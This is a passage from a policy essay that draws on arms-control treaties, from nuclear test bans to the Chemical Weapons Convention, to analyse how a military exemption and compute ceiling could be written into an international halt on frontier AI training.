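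The geologists had the better case, since the correction rested on measurable properties of the rock, while the critics relied mostly on uncorrected magnitudes. But better analysis of distant tremors did not settle the political dispute. *Test ban compliance*, in *Science*, judged remote seismology too inaccurate to verify the limit and described an American alternative called CORRTEX. Technicians bury a cable near the bomb and calculate the yield from the speed at which the shock wave crushes the cable. In 1988 each country let the other take measurements at its test site. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the success of those experiments led to ratification, under a protocol that provided for seismic and hydrodynamic (cable) measurement of tests with a planned yield above 50 kilotons. The US Senate consented unanimously in September 1990, which van der Vink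 and Paine say ended a debate of nearly a decade.

The parties had foreseen part of the difficulty and agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, though either side could ask for consultations about them (Knowledge's *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*). This was sensible, because a designer cannot predict a bomb's yield exactly. But it also made one suspicious reading weak evidence of a violation, so the two sides argued about patterns over many tests and the assumptions behind the yield estimates.

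There is no good evidence of large tests above the limit, but weapons development continued beneath it. The American W88 warhead, which entered service around 1989, has an estimated yield of about 455 kilotons, three times that of the largest test the United States allowed itself. Its designers could test at reduced yield and calculate its performance at full yield. AI developers similarly train a series of small models to predict how a large one will perform. A military laboratory could therefore stay under a compute ceiling and still learn how to carry out a much larger run later.

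### Bombers that counted as one warhead

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads. Under Article III, the parties counted the actual number of warheads on each deployed missile, but they counted each deployed heavy bomber as one warhead, whatever it could carry. An American B-52 can carry 20 nuclear cruise missiles, so 50 B-52s could carry 1,000 warheads and count as 50.

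Neither country keeps its bombers loaded in peacetime, so an exact count of weapons on board would normally have been zero. Counting each bomber as one weapon was a simple rule that inspectors could check by counting aircraft. The rule also rewarded a state for keeping bombers, which take hours to reach their targets and which both governments considered less dangerous in a crisis than missiles.

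New START had the most thorough verification of the treaties discussed here that limit whole weapons. The United States and Russia exchanged data twice a year, and each could make up to 18 on-site inspections a year. In the September 2022 exchange, Russia declared 1,549 warheads, one below the ceiling. By then inspections had stopped, initially because of the pandemic. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

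Both parties had agreed to a counting rule that left the extra bomber weapons uncounted. A drafter may accept a crude counting rule for the same reason, as long as someone first calculates how much it leaves out. A ceiling stated in chips, for instance, would treat an H100 and a much faster successor as equal, so a defence ministry could multiply its capacity by replacing old chips with new ones. Counting in H100-equivalents avoids that, but the parties then have to agree on a conversion rate for every new chip.

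### Five ceilings on an exemption

An exemption needs its own limit when the exempt activity uses the same objects as the forbidden one. States have written such limits in very different ways.

| What the exemption covers | Limit | Where | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old battleships kept as targets or for training (1922) | one target ship per power at a time; two training ships each for France and Italy | no rule | the other powers, without inspections |
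| Missile-defence launchers for testing (1972) | 15 per country | agreed test ranges | the other party, by satellite |
| Peaceful nuclear explosions (1976) | 150 kilotons each; 1,500 for a group | outside the weapon test sites | the other party, with data and sometimes observers |
| The most dangerous chemical agents, for permitted purposes (1993) | 1 tonne held; 1 tonne acquired a year | mainly one small facility | international inspectors |
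| Anti-personnel mines for training (1997) | "the minimum number absolutely necessary" | no rule | nobody routinely; states report each year |

The battleship exemption limited the number of exempt ships and made each one hard to return to war. Under the rules on scrapping, France could keep two ships of the *Jean Bart* class as gunnery or torpedo schools, and Italy could keep the *Dante Alighieri* and one ship of the *Giulio Cesare* class. Each had to lose its conning tower, the armoured post from which officers directed the ship in battle. A target ship also had to lose its guns, ammunition and fire-control instruments.

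Peaceful nuclear explosions were harder to limit, because a nuclear device that digs a canal is physically a bomb. The 1974 treaty on weapon tests left them out. The White House explained in *Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* that it waited until 1976 to seek ratification because the treaty would have been incomplete without a second one covering peaceful explosions. After 18 months of talks, the two governments set the same 150-kiloton limit for peaceful explosions as for weapon tests, so calling a weapon test peaceful would not allow a higher yield.

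The limits also had to cover explosions set off in groups. *The Containment of Underground Nuclear Explosions* gives the limit as 150 kilotons for each explosion and 1,500 for the group. A group totalling more than 150 kilotons was lawful only if the other side could identify and measure each explosion in it. A halt would need a comparable rule for developers who split one large training run into several smaller ones and later merge the results. Copying the equal limit would not help a defence ministry, because its exemption would allow no more than the general rule.

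### Fifteen launchers at agreed test ranges

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited US and Soviet defences against each other's missiles. It allowed each country 200 launchers for interceptor missiles at two sites, which a 1974 protocol reduced to 100 at one site. Article IV exempted systems "used for development or testing" at current or additionally agreed test ranges, where each country could have no more than 15 launchers in total. This allowed engineers to continue their work with too few launchers to defend a country.

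Each side monitored the other by satellite and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide things from them. A launcher is a large fixed object in a known place, and the limit of 15 launchers caused no serious dispute. The two sides argued about places and components that the limit did not cover.

In 1975 American intelligence noticed a new missile-defence radar on the Kamchatka peninsula, where Soviet test missiles came down. The United States had not understood Kamchatka to be a range for missile-defence testing. The Soviet side replied that a range had existed there when the treaty was signed, and the two governments then treated it as a permitted one. The treaty allowed testing at "current" ranges but had no binding list of them. If a training halt exempted "existing" military sites without listing them, a government could similarly claim that a newly discovered site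 had existed when the halt was agreed.

The Soviet Union committed a more serious breach, unrelated to the test exemption, by building a very large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in the Siberian interior. American satellites found it in 1983. The treaty allowed early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward, because a radar deep inland could help guide a national missile defence. The Soviet government said for years that the station was for tracking objects in space, but admitted in 1989 that the radar broke the treaty. The drafters were right to limit radars separately, because radars take years to build and a national missile defence cannot work without them.

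The limit of 15 also did not define "development". In 1985 the Reagan administration claimed that the treaty allowed it to develop and test space-based defences that used new technologies such as lasers. Senators who had studied the negotiating record rejected this reading, and the administration kept its tests within the older one. Over the treaty's thirty years, the parties got around it, or tried to, through an unlisted range, a misdescribed radar and a disputed definition, rather than by exceeding the limit of 15. The United States withdrew in 2002 to build defences that the treaty forbade.

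### One tonne of nerve agent

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997, bans chemical weapons but exempts small amounts of the agents, which armies need to test masks, detectors and antidotes and which some medical researchers also use. The treaty sets a detailed ceiling on this exemption. The most dangerous chemicals, including the nerve agents sarin and VX, are on a list called Schedule 1.

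The *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, lets a state keep Schedule 1 chemicals only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, and only in amounts that those purposes justify. A state may hold no more than one tonne in total at any time, and may acquire no more than one tonne in total a year from production, old weapons stocks and transfers from other states. Without the yearly limit, a state could make a tonne, use it up and make another, gaining production experience each time.

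The convention also normally requires a state that makes these chemicals to do so at a single small-scale facility. No reaction vessel there may hold more than 100 litres, vessels larger than five litres may hold no more than 500 litres in total, and production lines may not be set up for continuous operation. A state that wanted to cheat by making agents in bulk would first have to install new equipment, which would take time and give inspectors a chance to notice.

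Outside that facility, a state may have one other site for protective work, limited to 10 kilograms a year. Research, medical and pharmaceutical sites may also make up to 10 kilograms a year each, if the state approves them. Laboratories that make less than 100 grams a year for these civilian purposes need not declare anything. The convention expressly excludes protective work from this exemption, so military laboratories face tighter rules than hospitals. A country may have at most two sites producing for protective work, and it must declare any amount they make.

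A state must describe a new facility, with diagrams and an inventory of equipment, at least 180 days before the facility starts work. Each year it reports what the facility made, used and stored and, before the next year begins, what it expects to make. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit and can install monitoring instruments. At the small-scale facility they check that the declared quantities are correct and that the total does not exceed one tonne. At the other declared sites they also check that the quantities fit the stated purpose and that none of the chemical has gone elsewhere.

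One tonne is small compared with the stocks that countries held before the limit. Russia alone declared about 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons. The negotiators chose the number with war between armies in mind, and a tonne would be of little use on a battlefield. But about ten milligrams of VX on the skin can kill a person, so a tonne of VX contains on the order of 100 million lethal doses.

### What the Novichok poisonings show

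In September 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed its entire declared stockpile of chemical weapons. Six months later, attackers put a Novichok nerve agent, from a family developed by Soviet chemists, on the front door of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer in Salisbury, England. He and his daughter survived, but the agent killed a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, that July. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence for the attack, and Russia denied any part in it. In August 2020 the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny survived poisoning with a related agent.

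The attackers needed only grams of the poison, and nothing in the public record indicates that it came from a declared facility. It almost certainly came from work that the responsible state never declared, outside the one-tonne limit. Even perfect accounting at declared sites would not have let inspectors detect a quantity made elsewhere.

The convention's list of chemicals was a second weakness. The convention forbids using any toxic chemical as a weapon, listed or not, so the attack was illegal. But the one-tonne limit and the rules for small facilities apply only to chemicals on Schedule 1, and the Novichok agents were not on it. A state could have made them at an ordinary laboratory without having to make a Schedule 1 declaration, though it would still have broken the convention if it meant to use them as poison.

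The parties amended the list for the first time in 2019, adding three families of chemicals and one single chemical to Schedule 1, according to the OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2022). OPCW (2020) told governments that the existing rules on declarations and facilities would apply to the additions, so nobody had to negotiate a new verification system. The change took effect in June 2020, more than two years after the Salisbury poisonings. Navalny fell ill about ten weeks later, and laboratories working for the organisation found an agent in his samples that closely resembled the new entries but was not among them.

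No state is known to have exceeded the limit or to have rebuilt a chemical arsenal under cover of its permitted tonne, which the ceiling and the small reactors were meant to prevent. A ceiling that held equally well might still not be good enough for a training halt. One undeclared gram of nerve agent can kill one or several people, but if the advocates of a halt are right about superintelligence, one undeclared training run could do far more harm.

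A compute threshold could also have a problem much like the list's. If a halt forbade dangerous AI development in general but required reports only above a certain number of FLOP, work below that number would be treated like the unlisted nerve agents. It would be unlawful if it proved dangerous, but inspectors would be unlikely to see it beforehand. The parties would need a quicker way to change the threshold than an amendment that takes two years.

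### Mines kept for training

The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty prohibits anti-personnel mines but lets states keep some for training people and developing equipment to find and clear them. Article 3 says that the amount "shall not exceed the minimum number absolutely necessary" and gives no figure. Several delegations said during the negotiations that they understood this to mean hundreds or thousands of mines, not tens of thousands, but the treaty does not include those numbers.

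States interpreted the limit very differently. Norway kept no live mines. Turkey kept about 16,000, and Finland, which joined in 2012 and destroyed around a million mines, kept 16,500. By the mid-2000s, about 70 states together reported keeping well over 200,000. Some reported the same number year after year, which suggests their trainers used up few or none.

The treaty has no standing inspectors. States report their retained mines every year, and campaigners and other governments can use those reports to ask why one army needs so many more than another. This scrutiny had some effect. Spain cut its holding from 10,000 to 4,000, and Thailand cut its holding from more than 15,000 to about 5,000. But no state could show that another had broken Article 3, since each decided for itself how many mines were necessary.

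This loophole does little harm, because a few thousand mines in a training depot threaten hardly anyone. The same wording would be much more harmful in a training halt. A clause that allowed the "minimum compute necessary for national defence" would let the ministry that wants the compute decide the amount, and a ministry that feared its rival's progress could sincerely conclude that it needed a great deal. Published reports embarrassed Spain and Thailand into reducing their mine stocks, but a halt would probably have no such reports, since armed forces rarely publish their computing capacity.

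### What carries over to compute

Ships, launchers and mines stay the same between inspections. A party to the Washington Naval Treaty had six months to make a condemned battleship unfit for war and 18 months to finish scrapping it, and the others could follow the work. Even converting the Mogami class from light to heavy cruisers took months in dockyards. Chips in a data centre, however, can switch within minutes from answering analysts' questions to training a new model, and can switch back before an inspector arrives.

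A count of chips during an inspection therefore shows how much computing a site could do, but little about what it has done. A limit on capacity is still useful. The Chemical Weapons Convention's 100-litre limit on reaction vessels restrains a state even when no inspectors are present, and limiting the number of chips at a military site, or the speed of the connections between them, would have the same effect. This works only if the limit is low enough to constrain training. Armed forces that keep many chips for running models already have the equipment to train them, whereas a defence laboratory that tests gas masks has no reason to own a chemical plant.

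A FLOP ceiling is more like the convention's yearly limit on acquisition than its limit on stocks, because checking either one requires tracking what passes through a facility over time. Inspectors can partly reconstruct chemical production from the raw materials a facility bought and the product it still holds. Computation leaves no similar physical evidence, and inspectors cannot tell from a finished model's file how much arithmetic went into it. They would have to get the count from instruments that run continuously or from logs that the operator cannot alter.

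AI training is also harder to measure from a distance than a nuclear test. Seismometers on other continents can detect a test, yet the United States and the Soviet Union argued for more than a decade over how powerful each other's tests were. Outsiders may see a data centre's building and power supply, but a site that runs models day and night can look much like one that trains them. Scher and colleagues therefore make distinguishing the two activities the first task of chip monitoring. The cable beside the bomb is a better precedent than remote seismic measurement, because it ended the dispute by letting each side measure at the other's test site. But the two governments took 14 years after signing the treaty to try it, and a training halt would need on-site measurement sooner.

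A fixed compute ceiling also loosens over time because AI developers learn to get more from each FLOP, whereas a kiloton was the same in 1990 as in 1974, and a 10,000-ton cruiser could improve only so much at the same weight. For this reason, Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that an upper limit on training compute would not pause development, even if it were lower than the amounts developers commonly use. At the threefold yearly improvement that Scher and colleagues cite, a fixed ceiling would allow after three years what had originally taken 27 times as much compute. The 1922 powers planned for technical change by agreeing to hold a conference eight years after the treaty took effect. Eight years of threefold improvement would raise the effective ceiling more than 6,000-fold, so the parties would have to lower it on a schedule or let some body do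 so between conferences.

Finally, the ceilings in these treaties limited how much of a dangerous thing existed, because every additional mine or gram of sarin had to be manufactured. A compute ceiling limits only how much training armed forces may do. Once they have lawfully trained a model, its holders can copy the file to every base in the country, to an ally or to the company whose engineers helped to train it. The exemption therefore also needs a rule about who may hold the resulting models.

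## Setting a ceiling on military training compute

To write a declared ceiling into the exemption, the parties have to choose what to count and how high to set the number. They also have to agree on how to treat low-precision arithmetic, and on how the number should fall as training methods improve. One formula underlies all of this:

FLOP = chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation × seconds

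Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical speed that a training run achieves. It stays well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other.

An H100 can perform 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and about twice as many on 8-bit ones. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation, settings they call "realistic but optimistic". At those settings, one H100-equivalent performs about 10^15 operations a second, or about 3 × 10^22 FLOP a year.

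The example state's 20,000 H100-equivalents would yield about 6 × 10^26 FLOP a year. Epoch AI, a research institute that compiles data on AI models, estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the largest published estimate for a 2025 model. The estimate is uncertain because it relies on vague public statements by xAI. If it is right, the example state could match that training run in about ten months, provided its chips were in one well-connected cluster with enough memory.

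The largest training runs have probably grown since then. According to Epoch AI, the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. On that trend, the largest run of 2026 would use around 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP, equal to four years of the example state's entire capacity. A company could not spend four years on one model while its competitors kept releasing new ones, but under a halt nobody else would be releasing new models, so an exempt army could take that long.

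The figure of 20,000 chips is an assumption and does not describe any real army. Published estimates of who uses AI chips mostly cover companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), for example, covers five leading commercial developers, including OpenAI. Negotiators would need declarations from the armed forces themselves to know how a given ceiling would affect each one. The totals here are proportional to the number of chips, so each would be a tenth as large for an army with 2,000.

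### Runs, yearly totals or chips

The reference halt limits each training run separately because MIRI is concerned that a single model could become too capable. A military ceiling could also apply to each run, but at a higher level. A limit of 10^25 FLOP per run would allow the example state 60 runs a year, and it would benefit from nearly all of them. Its engineers could try many designs at full size and keep the methods that worked.

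A per-run compute limit does little to restrain total training at a large commercial site. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, found that the biggest site of late 2025 could complete more than 20 such runs a month. He expected Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to manage over 225 a month by the end of 2027.

A per-run limit also needs a definition of a run. Otherwise, engineers could train a model up to the limit, save its parameters and continue the next day under a new project name. The count therefore has to include every FLOP used to train the model's parameters, including those used on any earlier version it was built from. The definition in Scher and colleagues' draft covers pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and large searches for good training settings, as long as they change the parameters. It excludes the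 compute used to run one model to write training data for another, which technically counts as inference. A military laboratory could shift a good deal of work into that category.

A ceiling on the yearly total would stop the 60 runs, but inspectors would have to monitor how the chips are used all year. At 10^25 FLOP a year, the example state would use 1.6% of its capacity for training. The other 98.4% would be running finished models or standing idle, and the other parties would want to know that none of it was being used for training. Hidden training on another 1.6% of the capacity would bring the total to twice the ceiling, so monitoring that is 98% complete would be too weak.

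Counting by calendar year creates a smaller loophole. A ministry could use one year's allowance in December and the next year's in January to train one model with twice the yearly ceiling. Applying the ceiling to any twelve consecutive months would prevent this. A per-model limit alongside the yearly total would also prevent it, and would stop a state from saving up unused allowance for one very large run.

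Chips are the easiest thing to count, and a limit on them caps the training that armed forces could do, whatever they report. But the same chips also run finished models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that most of the world's AI computing probably does not go to frontier AI, so the size of a chip stock is poor evidence of how much training its owner does. Allowing the example state all 20,000 chips would permit 6 × 10^26 FLOP of training a year, while a limit of 320 chips, enough for 10^25 FLOP a year, would leave it hardly able to run models for its analysts.

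Some proposals limit a cluster's speed, in operations per second, as well as the size of each run. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, mention 10^20 operations a second and 10^25 FLOP per run as figures that regulators have cited. These two limits don't fit together well for an exemption, because the example state's chips reach about 2 × 10^19 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, a fifth of the speed limit, yet could pass the run limit in six days. Al Ramiah and colleagues also consider memory speed and the bandwidth between chips, since either can hold a cluster below its theoretical speed. They would use these measures only for secondary checks, because both are too complicated and variable to serve as the main trigger.

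| Limit | Training the example state could lawfully do in a year | What inspectors must check |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP per run | about 60 runs, 6 × 10^26 FLOP in all | the size of each run, and whether separate runs train one model |
| 10^25 FLOP per year | 10^25 FLOP | how all 20,000 chips are used, all year |
| 20,000 chips | 6 × 10^26 FLOP, in one run or many | the number of chips |
| 320 chips at listed training sites | 10^25 FLOP | the number of chips at those sites, and that chips elsewhere do not train |

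The last row combines a yearly total with the closed list of facilities. The listed sites would have too few chips to exceed the ceiling by much, even if the instruments that count FLOP there failed.

Defence ministries would object that 320 chips would need the whole year to use up the allowance. Finishing in a month would require about 3,800 chips, which could perform 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP if they kept training all year. A faster site could exceed the ceiling by more, so the parties would have to decide how much they trust the monitoring before they agree on the number of chips.

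### How high to set it

The formula also gives the hardware needed to reach a given ceiling. The table compares three yearly totals with the example state's capacity and published estimates for individual models.

| Yearly ceiling | Chips needed, working all year | Time on all 20,000 chips | Share of yearly capacity | Comparable models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 32 | 14 hours | 0.16% | a third of DeepSeek-V3 |
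| 10^25 FLOP | 320 | 6 days | 1.6% | twice OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B |
| 10^26 FLOP | 3,200 | 58 days | 16% | two-thirds of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 |

A yearly total of 10^24 would restrict an army more than the reference halt restricts civilian laboratories, which could complete any number of approved runs just below that size. A yearly total of 10^25 would let the army train one model a year at ten times the civilian limit, or a few smaller ones.

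A ceiling of 10^26 FLOP would let a military reproduce most commercial models of 2025. The first model that Epoch AI places above that level was Grok-3, in February 2025, and extrapolating the trend gives about 30 such models by the start of 2027. A military could therefore train models close in size to the largest that existed when a halt began.

Drafters might prefer a relative rule, such as a ceiling no higher than the compute used to train the largest model before the halt, but they would have trouble establishing that figure. Epoch AI labels its estimate for Claude Opus 4, 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, as speculative. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet it gives a range from 1.1 × 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, derived from Anthropic's remark that training cost a few tens of millions of dollars. Companies could give negotiators the true figures in confidence. Otherwise a ministry could argue for the top of each range,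 which for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is nine times the bottom.

There is no agreed method for choosing an absolute number either. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), which polled 166 experts in late 2024, begins by noting that it is unsettled which thresholds would be appropriate and how to set them. *The Limits of Thresholds*, by the language model developer Cohere, argues that compute is a poor proxy for both capability and risk, and that FLOP has flaws even as a measure of compute. These objections are strong against a law that sorts models into safe and risky ones, but weaker against a ceiling on an exemption, which only has to limit the total amount of work.

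#### Whether 10^24 FLOP and 16 chips are too low

MIRI's own thresholds have drawn the opposite complaint, that they are much too strict. Critics point out that the European Union's AI Act presumes systemic risk only above 10^25 FLOP and that California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one above 10^26, so a limit of 10^24 is far below anything a regulator has treated as the frontier. The comparison is a little misleading, because those laws determine which developers must file reports and assess risks, but allow the training. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recounts that the first compute threshold in force, set by Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023, also left training legal, and that Donald Trump has since revoked the order.

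One critic used the same formula to argue that the limit of 16 unmonitored chips is too strict. He calculated that 16 H100s, at 50% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, would need nearly 2,000 years to complete a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and said that existing models trained with that much compute have not caused a catastrophe. Assuming that methods improved tenfold and that the halt should keep such a run 50 years away, he arrived at a limit of about 64 chips. Another reader added that 16 chips would not have enough memory to train a frontier model.

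The tenfold allowance is the weak point. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three a year, it falls tenfold in about two years, and the 50-year margin starts to shrink soon after. The critic's figure would hold only if the halt also stopped research into better methods.

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that the thresholds are low because nobody knows how many FLOP it would take to train a superintelligence, or an AI that could automate AI research. Scaling laws predict how a model's error in guessing the next word falls as training compute grows, but it is difficult to translate that error into real abilities, and the laws assume that methods and data stay the same. MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog toward a cliff at an unknown distance, where the sensible thing is to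 brake.

Another reason to set a low ceiling is that 10^24 FLOP would train a more capable model by the time MIRI's agreement took effect, which MIRI imagined happening one or two years after it published the draft. A run of that size cost only around a million dollars in 2025.

MIRI also lists reasons to set the threshold higher. A run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips is much easier to notice than one of 10^24 FLOP on 1,000 chips, and a threshold that is too low gives up useful AI for no benefit. How low it should be depends partly on the purpose of the halt. Someone worried about job losses would want no model better than the existing ones, while MIRI mainly wants to prevent superintelligence and would accept somewhat better models if it knew where the danger began.

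MIRI itself judged that the frontier models of 2025 were not yet dangerous in the sense that matters for a halt. If that was correct, a single military run of 10^25 FLOP with 2025 methods would probably not be dangerous either, since it would use a fiftieth of Grok 4's compute. A run of 10^26 FLOP would leave a smaller margin, at a fifth of Grok 4's compute. MIRI's draft relies on a similar assumption for civilian training, that 10^24 FLOP is not enough to build a superintelligence with the methods and data available when the agreement starts. Under both ceilings, most of the risk comes from better methods.

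### Low-precision arithmetic

Computers can store a number in 32, 16, 8 or even 4 bits. Shorter formats are less precise but faster, and AI developers have moved to them because the speed outweighs the lost precision. The same ceiling can therefore permit very different amounts of training, depending on how the parties count operations on shorter numbers.

If the treaty converted operations by bit length, a training run of 10^25 operations on 8-bit numbers would register as 5 × 10^24 if the unit were a 16-bit operation, and as 2.5 × 10^24 if it were a 32-bit operation. With the 32-bit unit, an army with a nominal ceiling of 10^25 could perform 4 × 10^25 operations by using 8-bit numbers.

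Scher and colleagues close this gap by counting either the 16-bit equivalent or the actual number of operations, whichever is higher. An 8-bit or 4-bit operation counts as one, and a 32-bit operation counts as two, so a developer can't lower its count by switching to a format shorter than 16 bits.

Their measure of chips, by contrast, multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it processes, so an 8-bit operation counts for half as much as a 16-bit one. This is reasonable for comparing chips, but it means that one H100-equivalent has no fixed yearly output in FLOP. At 50% utilisation it yields about 1.6 × 10^22 with 16-bit numbers and 3 × 10^22 with 8-bit ones. A chip of the same rating that handled 4-bit numbers twice as fast as 8-bit ones would yield 6 × 10^22, so 160 such chips would be enough for 10^25 a year, compared with 320 using 8-bit numbers. If the parties convert a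 FLOP ceiling into a number of chips, they should assume the fastest format in which anyone can train.

Utilisation raises a similar problem. A ministry that reported 25% when its engineers were achieving 50% would halve its declared total, and outsiders could not easily prove the figure false. The parties could avoid the dispute by counting a fixed amount of compute for every hour a chip spends on training, as New START counted each bomber as one warhead. If they based that amount on 50% utilisation, engineers who later reached 70% would get 40% more training compute than the count recorded. Counting every hour at the chip's full theoretical speed would prevent this. The total would then include computation the army never performed, but the negotiators could compensate by setting a slightly higher ceiling.

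### Why a fixed ceiling loosens

Better algorithms and data reduce the compute needed for a given capability, so a fixed ceiling limits capability less over time. Published estimates of how fast this happens vary widely.

The figure that Scher and colleagues use, a factor of three a year, comes from models released between 2012 and 2023 and covers only pre-training. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, made a newer estimate at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into one capability score for each model, and then related the score to training compute:

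C = k ln F + b

Here C is the capability score and F is the training compute in FLOP. k measures how much a model gains from extra compute when the methods stay the same, and b measures the quality of the methods and data. To find k, Ho and colleagues compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama models, because the models in each generation share one training recipe. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. To keep C constant as b rises, ln F has to fall by 0.297 / 0.168, or about 1.77, each year, which means F falls by a factor of e^1.77, or about six.

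The range around this estimate runs from 1 to 50, mostly because k is uncertain. If k is small, extra compute explains little of the progress, and better methods explain more. The Llama 2 models alone give a yearly factor of 4, and the Llama 3.1 models give 20. Ho and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to drop it. When they tracked the models with the best methods rather than the most capable models, the central estimate rose to 9.

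By their figures, the scores of the leading models rose by about 0.55 a year, and better methods alone would have raised them by about 0.3 a year (range 0.1 to 0.5) with compute held constant. On the central estimate, an army under a fixed ceiling could therefore keep improving its models at a little over half the industry's pre-halt pace. At that rate, it would take three and a half years to make a gain as large as the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5, which is about 1.05 on this scale.

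MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) reports much faster change. It groups models released between 2023 and 2025 by their scores on a standard index, then fits a line for each score through the models that reached it with the least compute up to that date. The median line shows the compute needed falling by a factor of 16 a year, and a weighted average of the lines gives about 60. The author expected a factor of 20 for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

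Each of these lines runs through only a handful of models, and the results for single scores range from a factor of about 2 to 30,000 a year. In the discussion under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, one critic took this spread as a sign that the method is unreliable, and added that newer models are more likely to have been tuned to the tests. Newer models also do more of their reasoning while answering, so some of the compute has moved out of training. Still, the critic's central forecast was that the compute needed for one particular score would fall by a factor of nearly 13 in a year. He thought this forecast would overstate real progress, but agreed that a factor of three was too low for this kind of catching up.

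Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews this literature and finds estimates from 1.1 to 300 a year. It gives a best guess of about 10, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, and calls the evidence shoddy. A drafter could sensibly treat three as near the bottom of the plausible range.

#### Catching up and moving ahead

MIRI's high figures describe how fast others catch up with a capability that somebody has already reached. An army under a ceiling of 10^25 FLOP would be catching up from the first day of a halt, because larger models would already exist and it could use them to write training data for its own. This technique, called distillation, can save a great deal of compute. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of its teacher model's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. Three per cent of Grok 4's estimated training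 compute is 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, only a little above the ceiling, though a result from a small early model may not hold for one that large.

Catching up mostly ends when the army's models match those they learned from. Going further would require the slower kind of progress, which a compute ceiling might slow even more. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a review of past advances, which found that the most important ones needed large amounts of compute to develop and test. Some improvements also show their full benefit only at larger scale. In one set of experiments that Epoch AI discusses, the transformer, the design behind current language models, needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design, the LSTM, at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. If much of the measured progress came from growing training runs in this way, progress would slow once the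 runs stopped growing.

The experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP, however, so the conclusions about 10^23 FLOP are extrapolated over five orders of magnitude. A military ceiling would allow much larger tests. An army with 10^25 FLOP a year could run a thousand experiments of 10^22 FLOP each, so its researchers would be very unlikely to run out of compute for trying new ideas.

Progress may also arrive suddenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the invention of the transformer cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. A yearly schedule cannot account for a jump like that. If a classified laboratory made such a discovery, the other parties might not learn that their ceiling had become too high.

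### Lowering the ceiling every year

To keep the same capability out of reach, the parties would have to divide the ceiling by the rate of progress each year. The table shows the results for a ceiling that starts at 10^25 FLOP a year.

| Source of the estimate | Yearly factor | Yearly cut | Ceiling after one year | Ceiling after three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older figure in Scher and colleagues' draft | 3 | 67% | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3.7 × 10^23 |
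| Ho and colleagues | 6 | 83% | 1.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^22 |
| Epoch AI, author's best guess | 10 | 90% | 10^24 | 10^22 |
| MIRI, median | 16 | 94% | 6 × 10^23 | 2.4 × 10^21 |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60 | 98% | 1.7 × 10^23 | 5 × 10^19 |

Even at the slowest rate, the exemption would disappear quickly. Twelve chips could reach a ceiling of 3.7 × 10^23 in a year, and that ceiling is well below what the reference halt originally allowed any civilian in a single run. At the fastest rate, one H100 would reach the ceiling in 13 hours. The civilian limits would also have to fall. If they fell by a factor of three each year, the limit of 16 unmonitored chips would drop to fewer than one after three years. Scher and colleagues conclude that limits on compute alone cannot last, because ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous, and they would therefore ban the research itself.

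A military exemption could follow the same logic. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, approved training runs above 10^22 FLOP may use only methods listed by the coalition's technical body, and inspectors read the training code to check. If the armed forces could exceed the FLOP limit but had to use only the listed methods, their ceiling would loosen much more slowly. A defence ministry would find this hard to accept, since it would have to show foreign inspectors its code and data and could not use its own discoveries.

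Without such a rule, the parties would have to pick a rate of decline and accept the error. If they cut the ceiling by 83% a year to match a factor of six, and the true factor were three, the army would lose half of its real allowance every year. If the true factor were 16, the allowance would grow by a factor of 2.7 a year and reach 19 times its original value after three years. People worried about losing control of AI would choose a steep cut, because they think an error in the army's favour could be irreversible. A defence ministry would object to the cost of leaving a laboratory idle.

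The parties could also adjust the rate as evidence came in. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest an expert panel that could change thresholds quickly based on capability tests. When a model reached a known level of performance with less compute than before, the panel would lower the threshold. The proposal includes a large safety margin because the tests are imprecise.

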